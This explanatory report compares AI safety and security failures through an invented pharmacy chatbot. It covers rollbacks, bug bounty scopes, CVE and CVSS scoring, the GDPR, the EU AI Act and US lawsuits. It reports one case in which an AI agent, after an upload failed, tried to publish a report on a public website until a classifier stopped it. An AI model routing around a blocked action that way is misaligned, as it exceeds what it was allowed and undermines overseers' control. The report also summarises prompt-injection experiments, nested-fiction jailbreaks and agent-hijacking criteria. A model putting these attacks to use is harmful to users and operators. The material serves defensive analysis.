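In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a few users first and to more later. A rollback restores an earlier version. Anthropic released its classifier for Claude Code in stages. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it began as a preview on one subscription plan in March 2026, became available to all users in July, and became the default on several plans in August, though customers on the enterprise plan still had to turn it on.

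A small trial limits harm while it lasts, but it can miss rare faults. Suppose the pharmacy has 100,000 conversations a day and uses a new version in 1% of them. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 has only about a 50% chance of occurring in the first week. After full release, it would occur about ten times a day.

Staged release protects less against attackers than against accidents, because attackers may not be in the trial or may wait until everyone has the new version. Rollback helps against both if the old version is sound and the company can restore it quickly. OpenAI took about 24 hours to replace its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

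Rollback can also bring back an old fault. If the pharmacy restores last month's version because the new one gives rude answers, it may restore a mail tool that accepts any address. The chain should store its access rules separately from the model and prompts, so that it can roll back either without the other.

### Where remedies conflict

Stricter refusal leads to more false refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that safety-trained models were more likely to reject harmless questions that resembled what they had learned to refuse. Qi and colleagues describe a similar conflict in other AI models, where adversarial training improves worst-case performance but lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

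A repair can also cause failures that the old version prevented. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's Claude Code classifier, Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. If the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch about 60 of these and miss about 18 others. The total missed would fall to about 78, but an attacker using one of the 18 would now succeed. Tests after a repair should therefore include attacks that the old version caught.

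Reducing one risk can also increase another. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports a trade-off between a model's truthfulness and its refusal of harmful requests, and traces it to features inside the model. Fine-tuning a model to invent fewer drug doses may therefore make it refuse fewer harmful requests. The paper proposes separating the features involved in refusal from those involved in hallucination, then preserving the refusal features during further training.

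Retrieval reduces hallucination, but it also lets text written by outsiders into the model's context. Ghosh and colleagues measured this risk in NVIDIA's research assistant by adding attacks to the text it retrieved. They tested 14 attack goals with 105 runs each, and 12 were achieved at least once. One successful attack made the assistant report false financial figures, while an attempt to corrupt its medical facts never fully succeeded. As the assistant revised its report, the average risk score fell by 68% at one step and by 65% at the next, leaving about 11% of the original. But attacks typed in by the user grew stronger during the same process, so repeated drafting is not a general defence.

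The pharmacy could reduce this risk by restricting retrieval to approved leaflets, but the assistant would then have less information about new medicines. Even an approved supplier could send an altered leaflet, so the pharmacy would still need the access rules.

Detailed logs help investigators but expose private conversations. Qi and colleagues note that an outside AI provider may also be able to read them. *aiAuthZ* describes a compromise that encrypts the contents of each log entry and allows them to be erased without deleting the record of the decision. Each entry includes a hash, a short number computed partly from the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The hashes do not depend on the encrypted text, so the chain remains valid after erasure. The owner has to store the latest hash elsewhere, or someone who controls the database could rebuild the whole chain.

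This compromise still loses information. If the pharmacy erases conversations after 90 days and discovers a faulty leaflet on day 100, it can show which emails the assistant sent but not which of them contained the wrong dose. The pharmacy might keep the medicine name and number of tablets longer, with access limited to the pharmacists who investigate complaints.

Explaining refusals also helps both honest users and attackers. The software in *aiAuthZ* gives the caller a specific reason, such as the name of a forbidden file, and Progent returns the reason for a blocked call so that the agent can adjust. An attacker can use the same information to look for another route. An agent may also look for one when no attacker is involved. In one case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public website, but the classifier stopped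 it.

Explaining a refusal weakens some defences more than others. Telling a customer which word triggered a filter helps him reword his question, but telling him that the assistant can discuss only prescriptions on his own account does not help him get around the login check. The pharmacy can therefore explain its access rules openly. When it refuses a question, it can tell the customer how to reach a pharmacist without revealing the details of the filter.

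### The pharmacy assistant's controls

The table applies these controls to the invented assistant. "Prevents" means the control stops the failure within the stated scope, "limits" means it makes the failure rarer or less harmful, and "leaves" means it has little effect on the failure.

| Control | Wrong dose | Abusive reply or harmful advice | Theft of customers' data | Jailbreak for advice about sedatives |
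|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: tools work only for the logged-in account | Leaves | Leaves | Prevents theft of other customers' records through these tools; leaves text memorised by the model | Leaves |
| Human approval: a pharmacist reviews advice to customers with risky prescriptions | Limits | Limits harmful advice; leaves abuse | Leaves | Leaves |
| Output checks: compare doses with leaflets, screen for abuse and send mail as plain text | Prevents doses above the leaflet's limit; leaves errors in the leaflet | Limits abuse; leaves advice that is dangerous only for some customers | Limits the ways data can leave | Limits answers that the filter recognises |
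| Rate and spending limits | Leaves | Leaves | Limits how much one account can take | Limits the number of attempts |
| Reversible actions: hold mail for ten minutes | Limits errors sent by mail | Limits errors sent by mail | Limits theft by mail | Leaves |
| Staged release and rollback | Limits faults in new versions | Limits faults in new versions | Limits accidental leaks; attackers can wait | Leaves |

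### An order of work

Suppose the chain has 60 working days of engineering time before it launches the assistant. A reasonable order would be:

1. Five days to tie the lookup and mail tools to the customer's account.
2. Fifteen days to take doses directly from the right leaflet and refer the customer to a pharmacist if no leaflet is available.
3. Fifteen days to make the assistant ask about other medicines and pregnancy, and send risky cases to a pharmacist.
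4. Ten days for logs, staged release and rollback.
5. Five days for limits on messages, lookups and spending.
6. Ten days for an abuse filter and a set of tests to repeat after every change.

Account checks come first because they are cheap and one attacker might otherwise copy thousands of records. The next two items address the failures most likely to injure customers in ordinary use. Logs and rollback come before the filter because the chain will need them to investigate and reverse faults that its tests missed.

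One could argue that the dose checks should come first, since a wrong dose is more likely to kill someone than a disclosed prescription is. The chain can avoid this choice by launching without medical advice. It could answer questions about opening hours and deliveries while its engineers finish those checks.

This plan leaves no time for a specialised defence against jailbreaks. That is acceptable for an assistant that can only repeat advice available elsewhere. If the chain later let the assistant approve orders for sedatives, someone could use a jailbreak to obtain them, so the chain would have to keep final approval with a pharmacist.

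### Whether the categories still matter

One login check can stop a disclosure whether it would result from a model's wrong digit, a neighbour's query or a hidden instruction. Where a control removes access completely, the chain gains nothing by sorting these failures into safety and security, because an engineer can install the control without deciding which category the disclosure belongs to.

The distinction between safety and security matters when the chain decides whether a repair is sufficient. Suppose it buys a better model instead of adding the login check, and the rate of wrong customer numbers falls from one in 10,000 lookups to one in ten million. At 10,000 lookups a day, accidental disclosures would fall from one a day to about one every three years. The chain might accept this as a safety repair if it can also detect and correct the remaining errors, but it cannot accept it as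 a security repair because a neighbour can still type in someone else's number.

A small remaining rate of wrong doses may be acceptable. But the lookup tool also has to keep out attackers, and a low error rate does not show that it can.

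## How vendors and the law sort reported failures

A company that receives a report of a failure in an AI application has to decide who should handle it and how urgent it is. Many software companies publish rules for these decisions and run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. The rules show how each company distinguishes safety from security in practice. The distinction is different under data-protection law, the EU AI Act and court rulings.

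### What four companies accept

OpenAI runs two public bug bounty programmes. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 25 March that the new programme would accept safety and abuse problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Most of its scope concerns agents. A report qualifies if an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful in at least half of attempts. Reports of ways to reach data beyond a user's permissions go to the Security Bug Bounty instead, and staff can move reports between the programmes.

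A hijacked agent is a security failure whether failures are sorted by intent, by what needs protecting or by the property breached, yet OpenAI lists it under "Safety". The 50% rule spares staff from investigating behaviour they cannot reproduce, but it excludes attacks that would still be useful to a criminal. A hidden instruction that works 10% of the time fails the test, although it would hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 of them read it. A few tries are also not enough to apply the rule reliably, because an attack that works exactly half the time has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten.

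OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. OpenAI pays for more dangerous jailbreaks privately. In *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 July that it would run a continuing programme for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

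Google began paying for reports of flaws in generative AI in October 2023, but it left out jailbreaks. About a year later, it gave three reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

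Google's staff also had trouble reproducing other reported behaviour. When a prompt fails to produce the reported answer, they cannot tell whether the report is wrong or the answer appears only once in a hundred tries. Even so, about one in six of the more than 140 reports led to a product change, a rate similar to Google's other reward programmes.

In October 2025 Google opened a separate bug bounty programme for AI, with rewards of up to $20,000 before bonuses. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks and other content problems because Google doesn't consider a bug bounty "the right format" for them. The programme is meant for reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse, and Google asks people to report bad content through each product's feedback function. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* includes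 hallucinations among these content problems.

The SecurityWeek article lists prompt injection as out of scope, while the TechRadar article lists it as in scope. They probably differ because Google pays for effects, such as a change to a victim's account or a leak of sensitive data, whatever technique caused them. If so, an injection that only changes the wording of an answer would earn nothing. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an older document, made this distinction explicitly. Those rules also accepted the extraction of sensitive training data but not of public text. For example, extracting a patient's letter that the model had memorised would have qualified, but extracting a chapter of a published novel would not.

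Microsoft has widened the scope of its severity classification over time. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to its severity guide that covered only malicious behaviour, although the research behind it also dealt with accidents. Microsoft now rates prompt injection as Critical if the attacker can take another user's data without any action by that user, as in EchoLeak, and as Important if the user has to click something. Microsoft does not count getting an application to reveal its system prompt as a vulnerability.

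Microsoft assesses content problems separately, deciding only whether they are in scope for investigation and giving them no severity rating. Its list of in-scope problems includes hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, and help with harmful acts that is not widely available elsewhere. The list also includes false information when it is "created with the intent to deceive", so an invented dose does not clearly qualify, though Microsoft says the list is not exhaustive.

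Red Hat, which does not classify safety issues as vulnerabilities, also bases its two highest ratings on whether the victim has to act. Its lowest rating, Low, covers flaws that let someone fine-tune a model to give wrong answers. A flaw of this kind would be rated Low even if it made the pharmacy assistant recommend eight tablets. An ordinary hallucination recommending the same dose would get no rating, though it would put the customer in the same danger.

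The table applies each company's rules to the invented assistant as if that company ran it.

| Failure (invented) | OpenAI | Google, programme of October 2025 | Microsoft | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | In neither programme's list; possible case-by-case review | Feedback in the product | Content issue with no clear category | Safety issue, not a vulnerability |
| Abusive reply or harmful advice | Rude language excluded; harmful advice reviewed case by case | Feedback in the product | Content issue, in or out of scope, no severity | Safety issue, not a vulnerability |
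| Theft of another customer's prescriptions through a hidden instruction | Safety programme, if it works at least half the time | In scope as a leak of sensitive data | Critical, or Important if the victim has to click | Critical, or Important if the victim has to act |
| Jailbreak for advice about sedatives | Excluded | Feedback in the product | Content issue, probably out of scope if the advice is easy to find | Safety issue, if the only result is a forbidden answer |

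### Reports that fit no programme

All four companies would investigate the theft, but a report of a wrong dose might not reach an engineer. OpenAI may consider a flaw outside its categories if it leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. A dose copied from an outdated leaflet would have such a fix, because someone can replace the leaflet, but a dose that the model gets wrong in one answer out of 500 might not, since no single change will correct it.

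Reports can also get lost between companies. If a customer reports a wrong dose to the model's developer, the developer may be unable to reproduce the error because it has neither the pharmacy's system prompt nor the leaflet. The pharmacy has both, but may have given customers no way to report the problem. The pharmacy would do better to take every kind of report at one address, attach the logged conversation, and then send reports of disclosed records to engineers and reports of doubtful doses to pharmacists.

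### How common these rules are

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, looked at 264 companies from lists of AI products kept by the market-research firm Gartner. They found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI problems in their policies. The table shows how many times these policies accepted or excluded each type of failure.

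| Type of failure | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, so if one company changed its policy, the acceptance rate for hallucination would move from 14% to 29%. The order still suggests that companies mostly accept failures they can describe as a breach of access or a theft of their property, and mostly exclude those that consist of bad text. Their reasons for exclusion included a lack of demonstrable impact, difficulty in reproducing the behaviour, and the view that the behaviour is normal for a language model.

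Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with about 320 incidents involving these companies in a public database. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, failures and limitations of the systems 25%, and misinformation 15%. The policies concentrated on technical attacks, so people who encounter the most visible kinds of failure often have no formal way to report them. The mismatch doesn't prove that the companies have the wrong priorities, because this database, like those OWASP used, records some kinds of failure more readily than others.

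A vendor may fix an AI flaw even if its policy does not mention AI, as the coding company Cursor did with a prompt injection flaw. Such a policy leaves more uncertainty for the person reporting the flaw, who may fear legal action. A safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the others.

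The sample leaves out companies that, like the hypothetical pharmacy, buy a chatbot from a vendor and put it on their website. According to a preliminary analysis by Piao and colleagues, such companies have not yet adopted rules for AI reports.

### Why a data leak gets a number and bad advice does not

Security teams refer to a flaw by its CVE identifier, its number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability much as Red Hat does, by the threat to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The organisation that assigns the identifiers decides whether a report describes one vulnerability or several by considering whether engineers could fix each flaw independently.

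The pharmacy's lookup tool fits this scheme well if it accepts any customer number, because one component has one fault that gives an attacker access and that a login check would fix. A tendency to give bad doses does not fit, because a hundred wrong answers about a hundred medicines might be one flaw or a hundred, and retraining might correct some and introduce others. NVIDIA argues that CVEs are for discrete, fixable weaknesses and should therefore be assigned to the software around a model, where such weaknesses occur. A working group that reported to the CVE Board likewise said that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

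Jailbreaks are harder to classify. The CVE rules advise against counting the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, and most guardrails seem to fit that description. The rules make an exception for a specific fault in the technique's implementation. The software error that let 128 tokens past Anthropic's prototype classifier could therefore qualify as a vulnerability, but a cleverly reworded prompt probably could not.

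OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) excludes both jailbreaks and hallucinations. OpenAI reserves CVEs mainly for software it distributes, so it generally does not assign them to faults on its own servers, including data leaks. Microsoft, however, assigned a CVE to EchoLeak, which it fixed on its servers. The lack of a CVE is therefore weak evidence that a hosted application has had no serious leak.

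CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, published a notice about jailbreaks in 2025. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* described one method that used nested fictional scenarios and affected eight companies' services, and another that affected seven. CERT/CC called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but warned that the same wording worked almost everywhere. DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in its system's architecture.

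#### The arithmetic of a severity score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score of a flaw whose effects stay within one component is:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each scored 0, 0.22 or 0.56. If all three are 0, the impact is zero and so is the overall score. The other letters stand for how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a victim has to take part.

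The neighbour who logs in to the pharmacy and reads someone else's prescriptions causes a high loss of confidentiality, so C is 0.56 and the impact is about 3.6. The attack is easy, works over the internet and needs an ordinary login, so its exploitability is about 2.8. Together these give a score of 6.5.

For a wrong dose, C and A are zero. If integrity means freedom from unauthorised changes, I is also zero, and the score is 0 even if the dose kills someone. If integrity means accuracy, an analyst could set I to 0.56 and, with the same exploitability, get a score of 6.5. But exploitability has no clear meaning here, because nobody is attacking. CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, lets analysts record that a flaw could injure people, but it still applies to vulnerabilities that someone can exploit.

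A report of bad advice needs an error rate to be useful. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that problems with machine-learning models have to meet a standard of statistical validity, and that many reports of bias do not fit the accepted definition of a vulnerability. A screenshot of one wrong dose shows only that the error can happen. A pharmacist who asked 400 questions about a medicine and got 12 wrong answers would give the pharmacy chain an error rate to compare with that of the next version. The severity could depend on what the wrong answers would do to a patient.

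#### A score for jailbreaks

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic proposed a jailbreak severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale's four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easy the method is to find.

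The proposal followed a dispute over one jailbreak. Amazon researchers had reportedly got Anthropic's model Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. On 12 June, the American government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic suspended access worldwide. Anthropic's tests later suggested that several weaker models could do the same things, so the jailbreak would score low on capability gained. The pharmacy's sedative jailbreak would also score low on this criterion if a search engine gives the same advice.

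Resilient Cyber objects that the criteria ignore what the jailbroken model can access. The same jailbreak prompt is far more dangerous when used on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. CVSS base scores have a similar weakness because they leave out the circumstances of the organisation using the software.

### Personal data: leaks and false statements

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. An event can therefore be a breach whether or not anyone intended it. If the invented chain operated in the EU, it would have to treat a disclosure caused by the model's wrong digit as a breach, as it would the neighbour's lookup or a theft through a hidden instruction.

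Article 33 requires the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If a chain learns at 5 pm on Friday that its assistant has mailed a prescription to a stranger, it has until 5 pm on Monday. If the risk to the patient is high, Article 34 usually requires the chain to tell the patient too, without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches.

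The GDPR also covers some hallucinations, because Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and Article 16 lets people have errors about themselves corrected. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has filed complaints against OpenAI under these rules. In April 2024, it complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had offered to block information about him but said it could not correct the date alone. In March 2025, it complained in Norway on behalf of a man who ChatGPT had falsely said murdered two of his children, in a story that included true details such as his home town.

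OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but noyb argues in a complaint that a disclaimer does not remove the duty of accuracy. Regulators differ on what a correction would involve. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a model's weights do not contain personal data, and that a person's rights therefore apply to an application's output and not to the model. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Some models have memorised personal details and can reproduce them, which supports the Board's more cautious position.

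A wrong daily limit for ibuprofen is not personal data, so these rules do not apply to it. They would apply if the pharmacy assistant wrongly told a customer that she had a prescription for warfarin. The GDPR thus sorts hallucinations by whether they concern an identifiable person, which is a poor guide to how much harm they do.

### One article for accuracy and attacks

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, make it resilient to errors and faults, and protect it from outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change its behaviour or output. This protection must include defences against attacks such as corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers must therefore address both accidents and attacks, though the article describes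 them in separate paragraphs.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

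An assistant that answers questions from medicine leaflets is probably not on the list of sensitive uses, but it would be if the pharmacy used it to decide which emergency patients need care first. The provider would then also have to report malfunctions that led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, whether or not anyone had attacked the system.

### Lawsuits over what a chatbot said

Courts have reached different results on false statements. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court took into account that OpenAI warns users about errors and that the journalist had not believed the story. In Moffatt's case against Air Canada, by contrast, the customer relied on the chatbot and lost money. A pharmacy that invites customers to ask about doses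 is more like the airline, so a general warning may not protect it.

The cases about harmful advice have produced settlements and preliminary rulings. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, the judge refused to dismiss most of the claims and let the case proceed partly as a defective-product case. In January 2026, the companies told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle this case and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

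The Raine family's case against OpenAI raises the question of bypassed safeguards. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI listed unforeseeable use and misuse among its defences. Seven more suits against the company, several also over suicides, followed in California that month, and their claims about causation are allegations.

#### Whether a bypass protects the company

A person who sues for negligence in the United States generally has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Qi and colleagues argue that a user's deliberate bypass of good guardrails could prevent the person from proving causation, and that the lack of an agreed standard for protecting guardrails makes it harder to prove a lack of reasonable care. They cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks it is unclear what reasonable care would mean for the security of AI in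 operation.

The counter-argument is that a company may still be responsible for harm from someone else's deliberate act if it should have foreseen that act. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, if the likelihood of such an act is what made the company's conduct negligent, the act does not free the company from liability, even if it was a crime. For example, a locksmith who carelessly fits a faulty lock is still to blame if a burglar opens it.

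Developers would find it hard to argue that jailbreaks in general are unforeseeable. Google has written that there may be infinitely many, and CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in March 2025 that fictional scenarios could defeat their safeguards. Companies say they exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties because nobody can prevent them all, which is also evidence that they expect them.

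Even if the harm was foreseeable, the injured person still has to show that a reasonable precaution was missing and would have prevented the injury. If the advice about sedatives is freely available elsewhere, for example, the pharmacy assistant's answer may not have caused the injury. A court may also reduce the damages if the person who bypassed the guardrail was the one injured, but normally not if he used the advice to drug someone else, because the victim did not bypass the guardrail.
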